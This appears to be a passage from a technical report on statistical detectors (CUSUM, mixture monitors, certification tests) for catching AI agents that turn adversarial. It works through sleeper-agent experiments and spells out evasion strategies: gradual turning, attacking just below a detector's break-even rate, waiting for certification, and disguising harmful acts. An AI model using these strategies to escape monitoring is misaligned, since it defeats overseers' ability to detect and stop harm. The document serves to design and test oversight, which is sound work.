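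The moving window works poorly when an agent turns gradually. Suppose an agent raises its attack rate by one percentage point every 500 steps, which raises its flag rate by 0.75 points. The average of the last 500 steps stays only about 0.4 points below the current flag rate, however high the attack rate climbs. After 10,000 steps, the agent is attacking on 20% of its steps and has committed about 1,000 harmful acts. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM would typically have raised an alarm after roughly 3,000 steps and 90 harmful acts.

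Using a separate baseline for each type of task avoids many false alarms without adjusting to the agent's recent conduct. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* similarly compares weekdays with weekdays, and weekends with weekends and holidays. For the agent above, the baselines would be 2.5% for editing and 15% for clean-up. If the agent turned adversarial with an attack rate of 20%, the flag rates would rise to 18% and 28%. An editing step would supply 0.213 nats of information and a clean-up step 0.055. In the usual mix of tasks the average is 0.182, compared with 0.140 for the single baseline, so the first-order delay for γ = 10,000 falls from 66 steps to 51. During a week of pure clean-up the delay rises to 167 steps, because attacks are harder to detect when normal work raises more flags.

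Estimating a separate baseline for each task type takes more data. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) warns that errors in the estimated baseline have a "profound effect" on a control chart, so each type needs a sample large enough to keep those errors small. If one type needs about 13,000 innocent steps, as in the earlier example, ten similar types need about 130,000, and rare tasks may never supply enough.

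A model of task difficulty can pool data across task types, as the risk-adjusted CUSUM does across surgical patients. Steiner and Woodall explain that in surgery, the team establishes the risk model before monitoring starts. For an agent, the model could predict the chance of an innocent flag from the tools involved and the size of the codebase. It should not use the number of failed attempts so far, because a saboteur can fail on purpose to raise the predicted chance, and its flags would then count for less.

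Even a well-adjusted CUSUM's false-alarm rate varies with the cases it receives. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* finds this effect significant in surgery and notes that researchers usually suggest recalibrating the limits regularly. A team that sets the limit at ln γ doesn't need to recalibrate, because the false-alarm guarantee then holds for any mix of cases as long as each step's predicted rate is right. In the running example, this cautious limit adds about 20 steps of delay.

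The simplest response to a deliberate change, such as a new model version, is a planned recalibration of the detector on a sample of the new version's behaviour. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Statistical process control chart*, written for Australian hospitals, advises setting new control limits after a team has changed the process. The detector has no reliable threshold until the sample is complete, but a trial on old tasks can provide part of the sample before deployment. People have to review the sample before accepting it, because a version that is hostile from its first step would make hostile behaviour the baseline.

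A monitor update is easier to handle. The team can run the old and new monitors on the same stored steps that people have already reviewed, so any difference in flag rate comes from the monitor.

### Keeping a suspect period out of the baseline

When public-health agencies compare each day's count with a baseline of recent days, the first days of an outbreak raise the baseline and make the later days look normal. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) describes two remedies. One variant of the US early-warning system EARS compares today's count with the counts from three to nine days earlier, leaving out the two most recent days. The English method, Farrington Flexible, gives less weight to past weeks whose counts were far above the model's prediction.

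Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, delay updates to the baseline estimates of the CUSUM chart and two others. The delay made the run length before a false alarm less variable and improved detection considerably compared with the usual precaution of widening the control limits.

For an agent, the gap between the baseline and the present should be longer than the detection delay. A gap of 200 steps would usually be enough for an abrupt turn that CUSUM detects in 64 steps. A gap helps less against the gradual turn. Adding a 500-step gap to the 500-step window increases the difference between the current flag rate and the baseline only from 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points.

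After an alarm, the team can exclude the data from CUSUM's estimated change point onwards when estimating the baseline, and put it back if a reviewer finds an innocent explanation. Removing every stretch with many flags would make the baseline too low, because innocent runs contain such stretches too.

The team can also limit how much any one agent contributes to the baseline. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves that, for a simple detector, capping an adversary's share of the baseline data bounds the expected shift in the baseline, however long the attack lasts. For example, if a baseline pools 100 agents that each have a flag rate of 5%, and one turns and its rate rises to 20%, the average rises to 5.15%.

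### Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt's experiment

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested fixed and moving limits on agents that had to keep learning. They simulated five agents, each made up of the language model gpt-4o-mini and a database of memories. Of the 50 questions the agents dealt with, 40 had fixed answers, and the answers to the other ten changed with a probability of 4% per iteration. Each agent started with the answers to a fifth of the questions and could learn the rest only by asking the other agents, five questions at a time.

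These agents had to change to do their job. Agents that kept their first answer to each question soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Those that favoured recent memories did much better, but their behaviour never stabilised.

At each iteration, the researchers converted all the agents' answers into numerical representations and condensed these into one number for the whole system. They raised an alarm when this number was more than *k* standard deviations from the mean of a reference period. Unlike CUSUM, this method tests each iteration separately. When they fixed the limits using iterations 100 to 300, the number soon fell below the lower limit as the agents learned normally, which caused repeated false alarms. When they calculated the limits from the latest 200 iterations instead, the number stayed mostly within them.

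In a further experiment, one agent was a sleeper that behaved normally until iteration 400 and then began answering some questions with a planted phrase. The probability that it did so rose to 75%, over 10 iterations in the fast version and 800 in the slow one. In the fast version, the monitored number went outside the moving limits several times in a row. In the slow version, the limits drifted along with the system, and the number stayed mostly inside them. The honest agents' accuracy fell sharply after the fast defection and then partly recovered, while during the slow one it declined gradually to a lower level and stayed there.

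To measure how often this happens, Helm and colleagues ran 100 replications each with no defection, fast defection (now over 100 iterations) and slow defection (over 800). Hundreds of runs with a language model would have cost too much, so they used a simple program instead. The program gave the right answer when that answer was among the retrieved memories. When it retrieved a planted phrase, it repeated the phrase 80% of the time, about as often as the real model had. Fast defection caused a spike in alarms at limits of two, three and five standard deviations. Slow defection caused fewer alarms at every limit, and at five standard deviations it was nearly indistinguishable from no defection.

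Results were more mixed in larger simulations. In a network of 100,000 agents, each in contact with 999 others on average, 100 slow sleepers got the planted phrase into the memories of 57% of the honest agents. Alarms were 0.65 times as frequent as in matched runs without sleepers. In networks of 1,000 or more agents with only 50 questions, a single sleeper reached every honest agent, but alarms became 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent. So slow defection sometimes shows in the alarm rate, but a modest rise would be hard to spot without a clean copy of the network for comparison.

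### The detection window

A lemma explains why the moving limits fail. It assumes that, while nothing is wrong, the monitored values are independent and come from one continuous distribution with a fixed mean and variance. At step *t*\* the whole distribution shifts by a constant amount and keeps its shape. If the reference window holds the last *w* values, then

probability of an alarm at step *t* = the ordinary false-alarm rate, for every *t* ≥ *t*\* + *w*

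From that point on, the window contains only shifted values, and adding the same constant to every value doesn't change the comparison. The detector therefore has *w* steps to detect the change. After half of those steps, the average difference between a new value and the window's mean has fallen to half the shift.

The lemma doesn't exactly apply to yes-or-no verdicts, because a rise in the flag rate from 5% to 20% also changes their spread. But once the baseline is 20%, a flag rate of 20% is no longer evidence of a change.

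Helm and colleagues' main theorem covers an adversary that never makes a large shift within any one window. It adds four assumptions to the lemma's:

- Extreme values of the monitored number are very rare (its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian).
- Up to some total number of defections, the expected displacement of the system is roughly proportional to that number.
- The actual displacement varies less around its expected value when there are more sleepers.
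- At a defection rate of *p* per step, the monitored number drifts by an amount of order *p*, with random fluctuations of order √*p*.

For any displacement δ below a ceiling set by the system and any small probability η, if there are at least (2σ²/δ²) × ln(2/η) sleepers, some pattern of defection displaces the system by more than δ with probability at least 1 − η. Here σ measures how much a single sleeper's effect varies. The chance of an alarm at each step exceeds the ordinary false-alarm rate by an amount that shrinks towards zero for longer attacks. The proof spreads the same expected number of defections over more and more windows.

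The theorem covers less than the simulation might suggest. It assumes a fixed number of defections, so it does not describe a sleeper that ends up defecting 75% of the time. It also bounds the chance of an alarm at each step, not over the whole attack. With control limits at three standard deviations, a system that is not under attack sets off an alarm about once in 370 steps, so about 11 ordinary alarms would occur during a 4,000-step attack. Investigating any of them carefully might uncover the attack. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their own simulation violates the independence assumption and that they have not derived the theorem's conditions on displacement from how the agents behave.

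CUSUM has the same problem if its baseline also moves. It retains the evidence that builds up while the shift is entering the window, which gives it an advantage over a chart that judges each value separately. But once the window has filled, new values add no more evidence than those from a cooperative agent would. If the adversary's shift at each step stays smaller than the amount CUSUM subtracts, the total never builds up. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM accumulates harmless drift and raises false alarms. Running both kinds of chart may catch some patterns of defection that would evade either one alone.

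Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitoring procedure can both tolerate legitimate change and detect every adversary. They have proved only that moving limits miss some adversaries under their assumptions, and that fixed limits flag legitimate change when it is large enough.

### Information from outside the stream

The lemma applies because the baseline comes from the agent's own recent behaviour. A team with another standard of comparison can avoid the detection window, whether or not the broader conjecture is true.

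The easiest such standard to obtain is a record of known changes. Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, study machine bearings whose vibrations change both when the machine goes from idle to active and when a bearing fails. If the time of the harmless switch is known, CUSUM can use one pair of distributions before it and another pair afterwards, and remains optimal to leading order. If the time is unknown, the detector has to estimate it from the same data that may contain the failure. An agent's overseers usually know when they assigned a task, installed a tool or updated a model. They should keep the record of these changes where the agent can't edit it, because an agent that has turned adversarial could otherwise add a harmless explanation for behaviour the detector flagged.

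Reference tasks with fixed right answers provide a standard that need not change with the environment. In Helm and colleagues' slow attack, the honest agents' accuracy on the 40 fixed questions fell while the chart raised few alarms. A fixed minimum for that accuracy could have revealed the damage without penalising the agents for learning new answers to the other ten questions.

The same method would work for a single agent. Suppose an honest agent fails 1% of reference tasks and a turned one fails 10%. Each task provides an average of 0.144 nats of evidence after the turn, so a CUSUM with an average run length of 10,000 tasks between false alarms needs about 64 tasks to detect the change. If one step in 20 is a reference task, that takes about 1,300 steps, which is too slow for this test to do more than supplement the ordinary detector. The test fails if the agent recognises the reference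 tasks and behaves well on them, or if it attacks only in situations they don't cover.

Comparison with similar agents is faster. If 100 agents do the same kind of work and a new tool doubles the innocent flag rate to 10%, fifty steps from each of the other 99 give 4,950 verdicts. If the verdicts are independent, that is enough to estimate the new baseline rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. A turned agent would have a flag rate of 24%, and the first-order delay for γ = 10,000 would be about 113 steps. An agent that turns gradually can't shift this baseline, because its own steps are not in it. The comparison fails if all the agents turn together.

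*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) combines groups of similar agents with control questions. Bridgeford and Helm built 99 agents that answered as members of the US Congress, using each politician's tweets up to a given date, and questioned them at 14 points between 2018 and 2024. The questions covered public health, general politics, and sweets and chocolate. A general drift in style should affect all three topics, and ordinary political change should affect the first two. The largest shifts on public health clustered around the first two years of COVID-19, with a rank correlation of 0.51 between the size of a shift and its closeness to that period. The correlation was 0.34 for politics, which could be chance, and 0.01 for sweets.

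An overseer could similarly compare how suspicious an agent's conduct looks on tasks that involve passwords and on tasks that offer nothing to steal. A rise in suspicious conduct on both would suggest a new model version or an updated monitor, while a rise only on the password tasks would deserve a closer look. Bridgeford and Helm's test for individual agents gave false positives in 5% to 10% of cases instead of the intended 5%, and they had no principled way to choose which questions to include.

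Their method detects that behaviour has changed, but not whether the model, its tools, its stored data or its environment caused the change. Finding the cause takes a controlled experiment. *DriftGuard* (2026) runs such experiments on memory, comparing pairs of counterfactual runs to measure how one memory affects the agent's next action and later security and task results. If the suspicious behaviour disappears without a particular memory, the overseers know which entry to inspect, but they still have to find out whether it came from an honest user, a bad summary or an attacker.

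## Adversaries who adapt to the detector

An agent may know that a detector is watching it and roughly how the detector works. It can then choose when to turn, how often to act harmfully, and how closely each harmful act resembles ordinary work. Against CUSUM, it gains almost nothing by timing its turn well. A low attack rate is harder to defend against, and no detector works if harmful acts produce the same verdicts as innocent ones.

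### Choosing when to turn

Lorden's criterion already assumes that the agent turns at the worst moment, which for CUSUM is any moment when the total is zero. In the running example, with a limit of 54, the delay is then 64 steps. If the agent turned at a random moment, the delay would be about 62 steps, because recent false positives have usually raised the total a little. An agent that could read its total would therefore gain about two steps, or less than one harmful act.

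Ya'acov Ritov's 1990 proof of CUSUM's optimality explains why waiting gains so little. It treats monitoring as a game between the detector and an opponent who sees every verdict and decides after each one whether to turn. Let *S* be e raised to CUSUM's total, taken before the floor at zero applies. The opponent turns at the next step with probability

*p* × (1 − *S*) if *S* is below 1, and 0 otherwise

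where *p* is a constant. The opponent therefore turns only when the evidence is at its lowest. If we put this probability into Shiryaev's formula, the posterior odds that the opponent has turned always equal *S* times *p*/(1 − *p*). A threshold on the posterior is then the same as a threshold on CUSUM's total, and Ritov proved that CUSUM is the best reply to this opponent. The opponent's strategy is also a best reply to CUSUM, since the delay is longest when the total is zero. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

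In the game, every step of delay counts equally. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) points out that if the penalty for delay grows too fast compared with the evidence, CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule.

An agent gains far more by waiting under some other rules. If the detector keeps a running total with no floor, as described earlier, an agent that has cooperated for 1,000 steps can act adversarially for about 700 steps before the alarm. If the test ends before the deployment does, an agent that waits until then can act adversarially for the rest of the deployment without triggering an alarm.

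### Tests that end with a certificate

Wald's test stops once it has accepted an agent as cooperative. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Inderjeet Singh of Fujitsu Research of Europe works out how much harm remains possible under any such test. Singh's adversary is an outsider who can interfere with a system's inputs, but the argument applies equally to an agent that chooses when to turn adversarial.

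Suppose an evaluator watches a system, issues a certificate and then stops watching. An adversary that does nothing until the certificate arrives produces exactly the observations of an unattacked system, so the certificate comes at the same step, *S*₀, as it would have anyway. If the adversary then causes a harmful event with probability *v* at each step of an *n*-step run, the expected number of harmful events after certification is

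*v* × the average of max(0, *n* − *S*₀)

In the running example, Wald's test clears a cooperative agent after about 31 steps. In a 200-step run, that leaves about 168 steps unwatched.

A better test can't solve this. Singh proves that if an evaluator certifies at least 95% of clean systems, and each certificate allows 1,000 unwatched steps, an adversary that raises the rate of harmful acts from zero to 20% causes at least 190 such acts on average. This holds for every evaluator, including one that uses secret random numbers. A stricter test only requires more trials. Ruling out a failure rate one percentage point above a reference rate of 45% takes about 23,000 trials on average, and Singh's evaluations typically had 40.

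In one simulation, two robots controlled by language models earned a certificate after three episodes. The adversary then became active, and the robots' planned positions came too close together in 34 of the next 36 episodes. A second experiment used simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo. Singh continued each of 48 certified histories twice on the same four tasks, once with interference and once without. The agents committed violations in 96 of 192 tasks with interference and in none of 191 without it.

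Hiding the end of the inspection helped only partly. A language model directed the interference, and before each task it received a signal that read "review" 80% of the time during the inspection and 20% of the time afterwards. Its average estimate of the probability that the inspection had ended was 7% before certification and 74% after it. The model caused 2.07 violations per eight tasks, compared with 1.41 when the signals were random. Counting all the missing outcomes against this gap reduces it from 0.67 to 0.28, which could be chance. The model also often acted too early, which delayed or prevented certification.

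The defender's remedy is to keep watching, and to keep the power to stop the agent, for as long as it can act.

### Choosing how often to act

A detector that runs continuously can still miss attacks at a low rate. The block rule from the section on CUSUM raises an alarm at 12 flagged steps in 100, so it allows 11. If an agent commits *h* harmful acts in a block, the monitor flags 5 + 0.75*h* steps on average, which reaches 11 when *h* is 8. An agent that can see the count of flagged steps could therefore commit about eight harmful acts in every block, or 800 in 10,000 steps. The total harm grows in proportion to the length of the deployment.

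CUSUM has a similar weakness. In the version built for a 20% flag rate, the total falls on average when the attack rate is below about 8%. A chance cluster of flags can still trigger the alarm if the agent can't see the total. At an attack rate of 7%, this happens after about 730 steps, by which time the agent has committed about 50 harmful acts. An agent that can see the total can avoid those clusters and again commit about eight harmful acts per 100 steps.

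A CUSUM designed to detect a smaller change tolerates less deviation from cooperative behavior. The delays in the table are for alarm limits that guarantee an average run length of 10,000 steps.

| Flag rate the CUSUM is built for | Attack rate below which its total falls | Harmful acts this allows in 10,000 steps | Delay if the agent attacks on 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 800 | 64 |
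| 10% | 3% | 300 | 97 |
| 6.5% | 1% | 100 | about 230 |

Designing the detector for a smaller change reduces the exposure, but the harm still grows in proportion to time, and the detector becomes slower to catch a faster attacker.

An agent can do some damage before it is detected, even if the CUSUM is tuned to its exact attack rate. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) studies an adversary that knows the required average run length γ and chooses the size of the change accordingly. The paper measures damage as the size of the change multiplied by the detection delay. The adversary does the most damage when it shrinks the change in proportion to 1/√γ, and this maximum damage grows in proportion to √γ.

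Their follow-up, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, treats observations that arrive one at a time, as verdicts do. They prove that two old approximations for CUSUM become exact as the change gets smaller:

average run length = (e^*h* − *h* − 1)/*I*₀

delay = (e^−*h* + *h* − 1)/*I*

Here *h* is the limit in nats, *I* is the information per step, and *I*₀ is the average evidence the total loses on each innocent step. The approximations work well in the running example, where they give a delay of 42 steps for a run length of 10,000, while the exact equations gave 43 steps for 10,800.

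For very low attack rates, these formulas give much lower estimates of harm than the first-order formula behind the earlier harm table. At an attack rate of 1%, they give a delay of about 2,200 steps and 22 harmful acts, while the first-order formula gave 16,300 steps and 163 harmful acts. Even a detector that ignored the verdicts and raised an alarm at random, once in 10,000 steps on average, would do better than the first-order figures. At this run length, 22 harmful acts is also roughly the worst case for any attack rate. With a run length of 1,000,000 steps, the worst attack rate is about 0.1%, and the agent commits about 220 harmful acts before the alarm.

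### The mixture monitor's square-root bound

A real team doesn't know the attack rate. Singh proves that a mixture monitor can still keep the harm to roughly the square root of the deployment's length. The monitor averages the likelihood ratios for *H* evenly spaced flag rates above p₀, where *H* is the number of steps in the deployment. It permanently stops the agent when the average reaches 1/α. If the agent never turns, the chance of a false alarm during the whole deployment is at most α. For deployments of at least eight steps, whatever the adversary does,

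flagged steps − p₀ × steps taken ≤ √(½ × *H* × (ln(*H*/α) + ε)) + 1

where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀).

As long as the monitor has not raised an alarm, the average of the *H* ratios is below 1/α, so every ratio is below *H*/α. One of the assumed rates is always close to the flag rate observed so far, and its ratio grows quickly if the observed rate stays well above p₀. The observed rate therefore has to move closer to p₀ the longer the deployment runs without an alarm. This argument uses only the verdicts, so it holds even if the adversary sees the monitor's total at every step.

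The table shows the bound for the running example with α at 5%. Dividing excess flags by 0.75 converts them into harmful acts. The formula is loose when flags are rare, so the values in the last column come from solving the underlying inequality directly.

| Steps in the deployment | Harmful acts allowed at an 8% attack rate | Mixture monitor, Singh's formula | Mixture monitor, direct calculation |
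|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 50 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 390 | 150 |
| 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 4,400 | 1,700 |

The guarantee helps little in a 200-step run but a lot in a long one. Singh also calculated the most harm that an ideal adversary could do in two simulated robot tasks of 100 episodes. Under the mixture monitor, the adversary could cause 13.7 and 14.5 events beyond the reference rate, compared with 35.2 and 24.4 under a monitor that assumed a single attack rate. Doubling the number of episodes multiplied the mixture figures by about 1.45, close to the square root of 2.

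The bound holds only if the adversary cannot alter the record of verdicts and an alarm ends the deployment for good. The false-alarm guarantee also requires that the chance of a flag on an innocent step, given everything before it, never exceeds p₀. A cautious team will set p₀ a little too high, and the adversary can exploit the difference. If the monitor flags 4% of innocent steps but the team assumes 5%, the agent can commit about 130 extra harmful acts in 10,000 steps, and this extra number grows in proportion to time. The bound also counts all harmful acts equally, however severe they are.

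Singh's mixture monitor is slow to catch an abrupt turn late in a long deployment because it evaluates the whole record together. Suppose an agent cooperates for the first 5,000 of 10,000 steps, then attacks on 20% of the remaining steps. The monitor raises an alarm roughly 440 steps after the turn, compared with 64 for CUSUM.

The version described earlier, which also tries every possible change point, reduces this to about 100 steps. It keeps a square-root bound because the first step of the deployment is one of the change points it tries. It needs a higher limit to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, which raises the directly calculated figure for 10,000 steps from 150 harmful acts to about 200. That seems a good trade for almost any deployment.

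### The live test

In Singh's live test on AgentDojo, a language model directed the attack and could see the monitor's total. The section on harm gave the main results, and the table adds how often the adversary interfered and how much work the agents did.

| Monitor | Deployments stopped | Mean tasks carried out | Tasks on which the adversary interfered | Violations per deployment | Violations per task carried out |
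|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 99% | 12.00 | 0.50 |
| Fixed, assuming a 50% rate | 38 of 48 | 16.69 | 58% | 4.71 | 0.28 |
| Mixture | 45 of 48 | 12.21 | 68% | 3.81 | 0.31 |

The mixture monitor prevented 8.19 violations per deployment, mostly by ending the work early. At the unmonitored rate of one violation per two tasks, the 11.79 tasks that never ran would have produced 5.90 of these violations, or 72%. The other 28% were prevented because the adversary held back while it was being watched. Under the fixed monitor, the two effects were about equal.

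The mixture monitor allowed 0.90 fewer violations per deployment than the fixed one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval is 0.42 to 1.35). But the reduction came entirely from stopping more work, since the mixture monitor allowed slightly more violations per task. It gave up about five tasks for each additional violation it prevented, which is worthwhile only if preventing a violation matters more than completing those tasks.

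The test also provides little evidence about the square-root bound, because with only 24 tasks the bound allows more violations than the adversary caused with no monitor. Singh calculates that a perfect adversary could have caused 5.62 violations under the mixture monitor and 5.92 under the fixed one, so in theory the two monitors are almost equal over 24 tasks.

The lack of false alarms in the 48 deployments without interference is weak evidence, because the monitors counted verified violations and those agents committed none. A harder test would use a monitor that flags 5% of innocent steps.

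### Harmful acts that look innocent

The rise in the flag rate depends on the attack rate and on how often the monitor flags a harmful act. An agent that lowers either one becomes harder to detect. Attacking less often also reduces the harm per step, which is why the worst case above was only 22 acts, but making harmful acts less visible doesn't reduce the damage each one does.

The next table shows the detection delays for an agent that always attacks on 20% of its steps. The delays come from the two formulas from Ramtin and colleagues, with an average run length of 10,000 steps and a CUSUM built for the true flag rate.

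| Harmful steps flagged | Flag rate after the change | Information per step | Delay | Harmful acts before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.140 | 42 | 8 |
| 40% | 12% | 0.038 | 125 | 25 |
| 20% | 8% | 0.0081 | 410 | 83 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.0010 | 1,650 | 330 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

In the last row, the monitor flags harmful and innocent steps equally often, so an alarm comes only by chance, after the same average wait as for an innocent agent. Ramtin and colleagues call an adversary covert when the delay grows in proportion to the average run length, which happens when the information per step is of order 1/γ or smaller. Raising the limit to reduce false alarms then lengthens the delay and the average run length by the same factor.

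No choice of CUSUM, mixture or prior can improve the last row, because the monitor's verdicts contain no information about the change. The defender has to improve the monitor or give it other evidence. For example, a monitor that reads the agent's account of its work could also read the logs of the tools the agent called.

### Abrupt and protracted diversion

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the choice between fast and slow attacks for decades. A plant operator could remove plutonium all at once (abrupt diversion) or in small amounts over many months (protracted diversion). At the end of each accounting period, inspectors compare the amount of material that should be present with the amount they measure. The difference, called material unaccounted for, averages zero if nothing is missing, but measurement errors make it vary.

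Suppose somebody removes a total amount *L* in equal parts over *N* periods, and each period's balance has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The evidence per period is (*L*/*N*)²/(2σ²) nats, so the total is

*L*²/(2*N*σ²)

Spreading the same loss over ten times as many periods leaves a tenth of the evidence. Similarly, twenty harmful acts by an agent provide about 14 nats of evidence over 100 steps but 2.2 over 1,000.

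Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared Wald's test, Page's test (CUSUM) and a modified Page's test on the expected time to detect a loss and the probability of detecting an abrupt one. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* argues that no test can be both the most sensitive and the most timely, so one has to compare procedures numerically on chosen patterns of loss. CUSUM became a standard choice because it detects most patterns fairly well, although it is seldom the best test for any one of them. Some statisticians proposed running two CUSUM tests side by side, one set for abrupt losses and the other for protracted ones.

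Successive material balances in nuclear accounting are also correlated. One period's closing inventory is the next period's opening inventory, so an error in measuring it affects both balances. *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data* (Burr and Hamada, 2014) transforms the balances to remove this correlation, then applies a joint CUSUM to detect protracted diversion.

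Nuclear inspectors can measure an accumulated loss directly, however slowly it happened, because missing material stays missing. A stream of verdicts doesn't provide such a measure, but an agent's overseers can sometimes get one by reconciling bank balances, counting exported records or comparing a codebase with a trusted copy.

### Worst undetected damage

Engineers who protect power grids and water plants have gone further and assumed an attacker that the detector never catches. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the plant's model, the statistical test and the alarm threshold, and adjusts its interference to stay below whatever threshold the defender sets.

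Urbina and colleagues evaluate a detector by plotting the most damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, the better detector allows less undetected damage. The usual ROC curve, which plots the share of attacks detected against the share of false alarms at each threshold, is useless here because the share of attacks detected is always zero.

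This measure revealed a weakness that ordinary tests had missed. At a room-sized water treatment plant, CUSUM with a simple model of the water's pH detected every attack the researchers first tried. But an attack designed to stay undetected could push the pH below 5, the level at which the water damages the plant's filters and pipes, in less than three minutes. With a more accurate model of the chemistry, this took more than five minutes.

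The researchers also compared CUSUM with "stateless" tests, which evaluate each reading separately and had been used in most earlier work. In an attack on a water tank, CUSUM could prevent a spill with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. The stateless test could prevent one only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM also did better on data from a large working water utility and in simulations of a power grid.

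The reason for CUSUM's advantage also explains its blind spot. An attacker can distort every reading by the full threshold without triggering a stateless test, but once CUSUM's total is at its limit, the attacker can distort each reading only by the amount that CUSUM subtracts. Over a long attack, the damage therefore depends mainly on that amount and hardly on the alarm limit. Likewise, in the running example, changing the limit of 54 does not change the 8% attack rate at which the total, on average, neither rises nor falls.

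Urbina and colleagues also found that the plant's design can limit the damage. When the attacker controlled the power grid's equipment but not its sensors, a controller that corrected accumulated errors brought the frequency back to normal. Attackers who falsified the sensors did lasting damage whether or not the controller corrected accumulated errors. An attacker who controlled all the sensors and equipment could drive the plant into any state while making every reading look normal. With an AI agent, the equivalent protection is to deny it access to the logs that the monitor reads.

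### Shrinking the exposure

Hiding the detector's total helps more than hiding its limit. An agent that can't see the total has to accept the risk that a chance cluster of flags will push the total over the limit. Hiding the limit adds less because the total tends to fall, whatever the limit is, when the agent's flag rate is below break-even. A team should also assume that secrets leak, since the adversary in Singh's experiment could infer a hidden certificate from noisy signals.

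Randomising the test did not help in Singh's calculations. In seven comparisons, secretly drawing the test from several options allowed more harm after certification than using a single public test that was about as likely to certify a clean system. In one comparison, the expected number of harmful events was 100 with the secret draw and 74 with the public test. The calculations assume that the adversary acts at a constant rate. An adversary that waits for the certificate does not need to know which test the evaluator drew.

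An agent that knows when a check is coming can avoid it, but random inspections can catch an attack that lasts. If an attack takes up a share *s* of a deployment and inspectors make *k* checks at random times, the chance that every check misses it is (1 − *s*)^*k*. Ten checks would have a 35% chance of missing an attack that lasts a tenth of the deployment.

Carrying the CUSUM total from one run to the next prevents an agent from starting each run at zero, with the full limit available again. In the running example, a harmful act adds 6.2 units to the total on average and an innocent step subtracts 0.55. With a limit of 54, an agent that can see its total could commit about 24 harmful acts in a 200-step run if the total restarts at zero each time, but only about 16 per run if it carries over. Those 16 remain possible because innocent steps keep lowering the total, so a team that wants to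 eliminate them also needs a mixture monitor.

Two detectors built for different attack rates can cover both with less delay than one detector can. Suppose a team runs one CUSUM built for a flag rate of 20% and another built for 6.5%, each with half of the allowed false alarms. Halving the allowance raises each limit by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which adds about five steps to the delay against a 20% attacker. The pair detects that attacker in about 70 steps, compared with 230 for the sensitive CUSUM alone, and both totals fall only at attack rates below about 1%. A second monitor that reads different records adds a separate kind of protection, against harmful acts that look innocent to the first.

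Minimax-robust design (see the section on CUSUM) builds the detector for the behaviour on the team's list that is hardest to tell from normal. *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2023) applies this when the list is a convex set, meaning that it contains every blend of its members. The resulting CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay to leading order. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2022) cautions that an exactly optimal robust sequential test does not exist in general.

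An adaptive agent has an incentive to choose a behaviour just outside the list. For example, if the smallest listed attack rate is 7%, the design is the CUSUM in the 10% row of the earlier table. It offers no guarantee for attack rates below 7%, and at rates below 3% its total falls on average. Adding smaller attack rates to the list makes the detector slower, and if the list included an attack that leaves the verdicts unchanged, no detector could meet the requirement. The team has to decide how much undetected harm it can tolerate and choose the limit of the list accordingly.

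*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) extends robust design to a defender who has several kinds of test but can run only one at a time. Its algorithm limits the average share of time each test runs before the change and minimises the worst-case detection delay to leading order. An agent's overseers could use this to run an expensive monitor on a small share of steps and a cheap one on the rest. The agent must not learn which monitor is running, or it could save its harmful acts for the cheap one.

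## Testing the detector and acting on its alarms

Most of the detection delays so far come from formulas and assumed rates. Before relying on a detector, a team should test it on records of its own agents, where verdicts cluster and tasks change. The team also has to decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm.

### A test with planted changes

The test needs innocent runs that people have reviewed, and runs in which the team made the agent turn at a known step. The easiest way to plant a change is to take the monitor's verdicts from an innocent run and, from step 101 onwards, replace a fifth of them with its verdicts on labelled harmful steps. This leaves out anything else a turned agent would do differently. A more realistic method is to put an injected instruction in a file the agent will open at about step 100, or to give the model a secret order to start sabotaging its work then.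 But METR warned that its own instructed saboteurs were often obvious. Some agents will also ignore an injection, so somebody has to confirm whether and when each agent turned. At an attack rate of 20%, the first harmful act comes four steps after the change point on average, so a comparison of detectors must measure every delay from the same event.

The team needs separate sets of innocent runs to measure the flag rates, to set the threshold and to count false alarms in the final test. It should fix the weights and the threshold before it looks at the final test runs. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Sunny Dubey wrote some automatic checks after inspecting the failures in one set of runs. The checks caught 60% of those failures and, without further changes, 54% of the failures in 120 later runs.

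For a fair comparison, the team sets every detector's threshold to the same false-alarm budget, then checks on the final innocent runs that each stays within it. A small test can't confirm a strict budget. Dubey's checks raised no false alarms in 63 correct runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.6%. If a detector catches 40 of 50 planted changes, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is 67% to 89%. Running all the detectors on the same records makes the comparison more precise, because only the runs where they disagree affect it.

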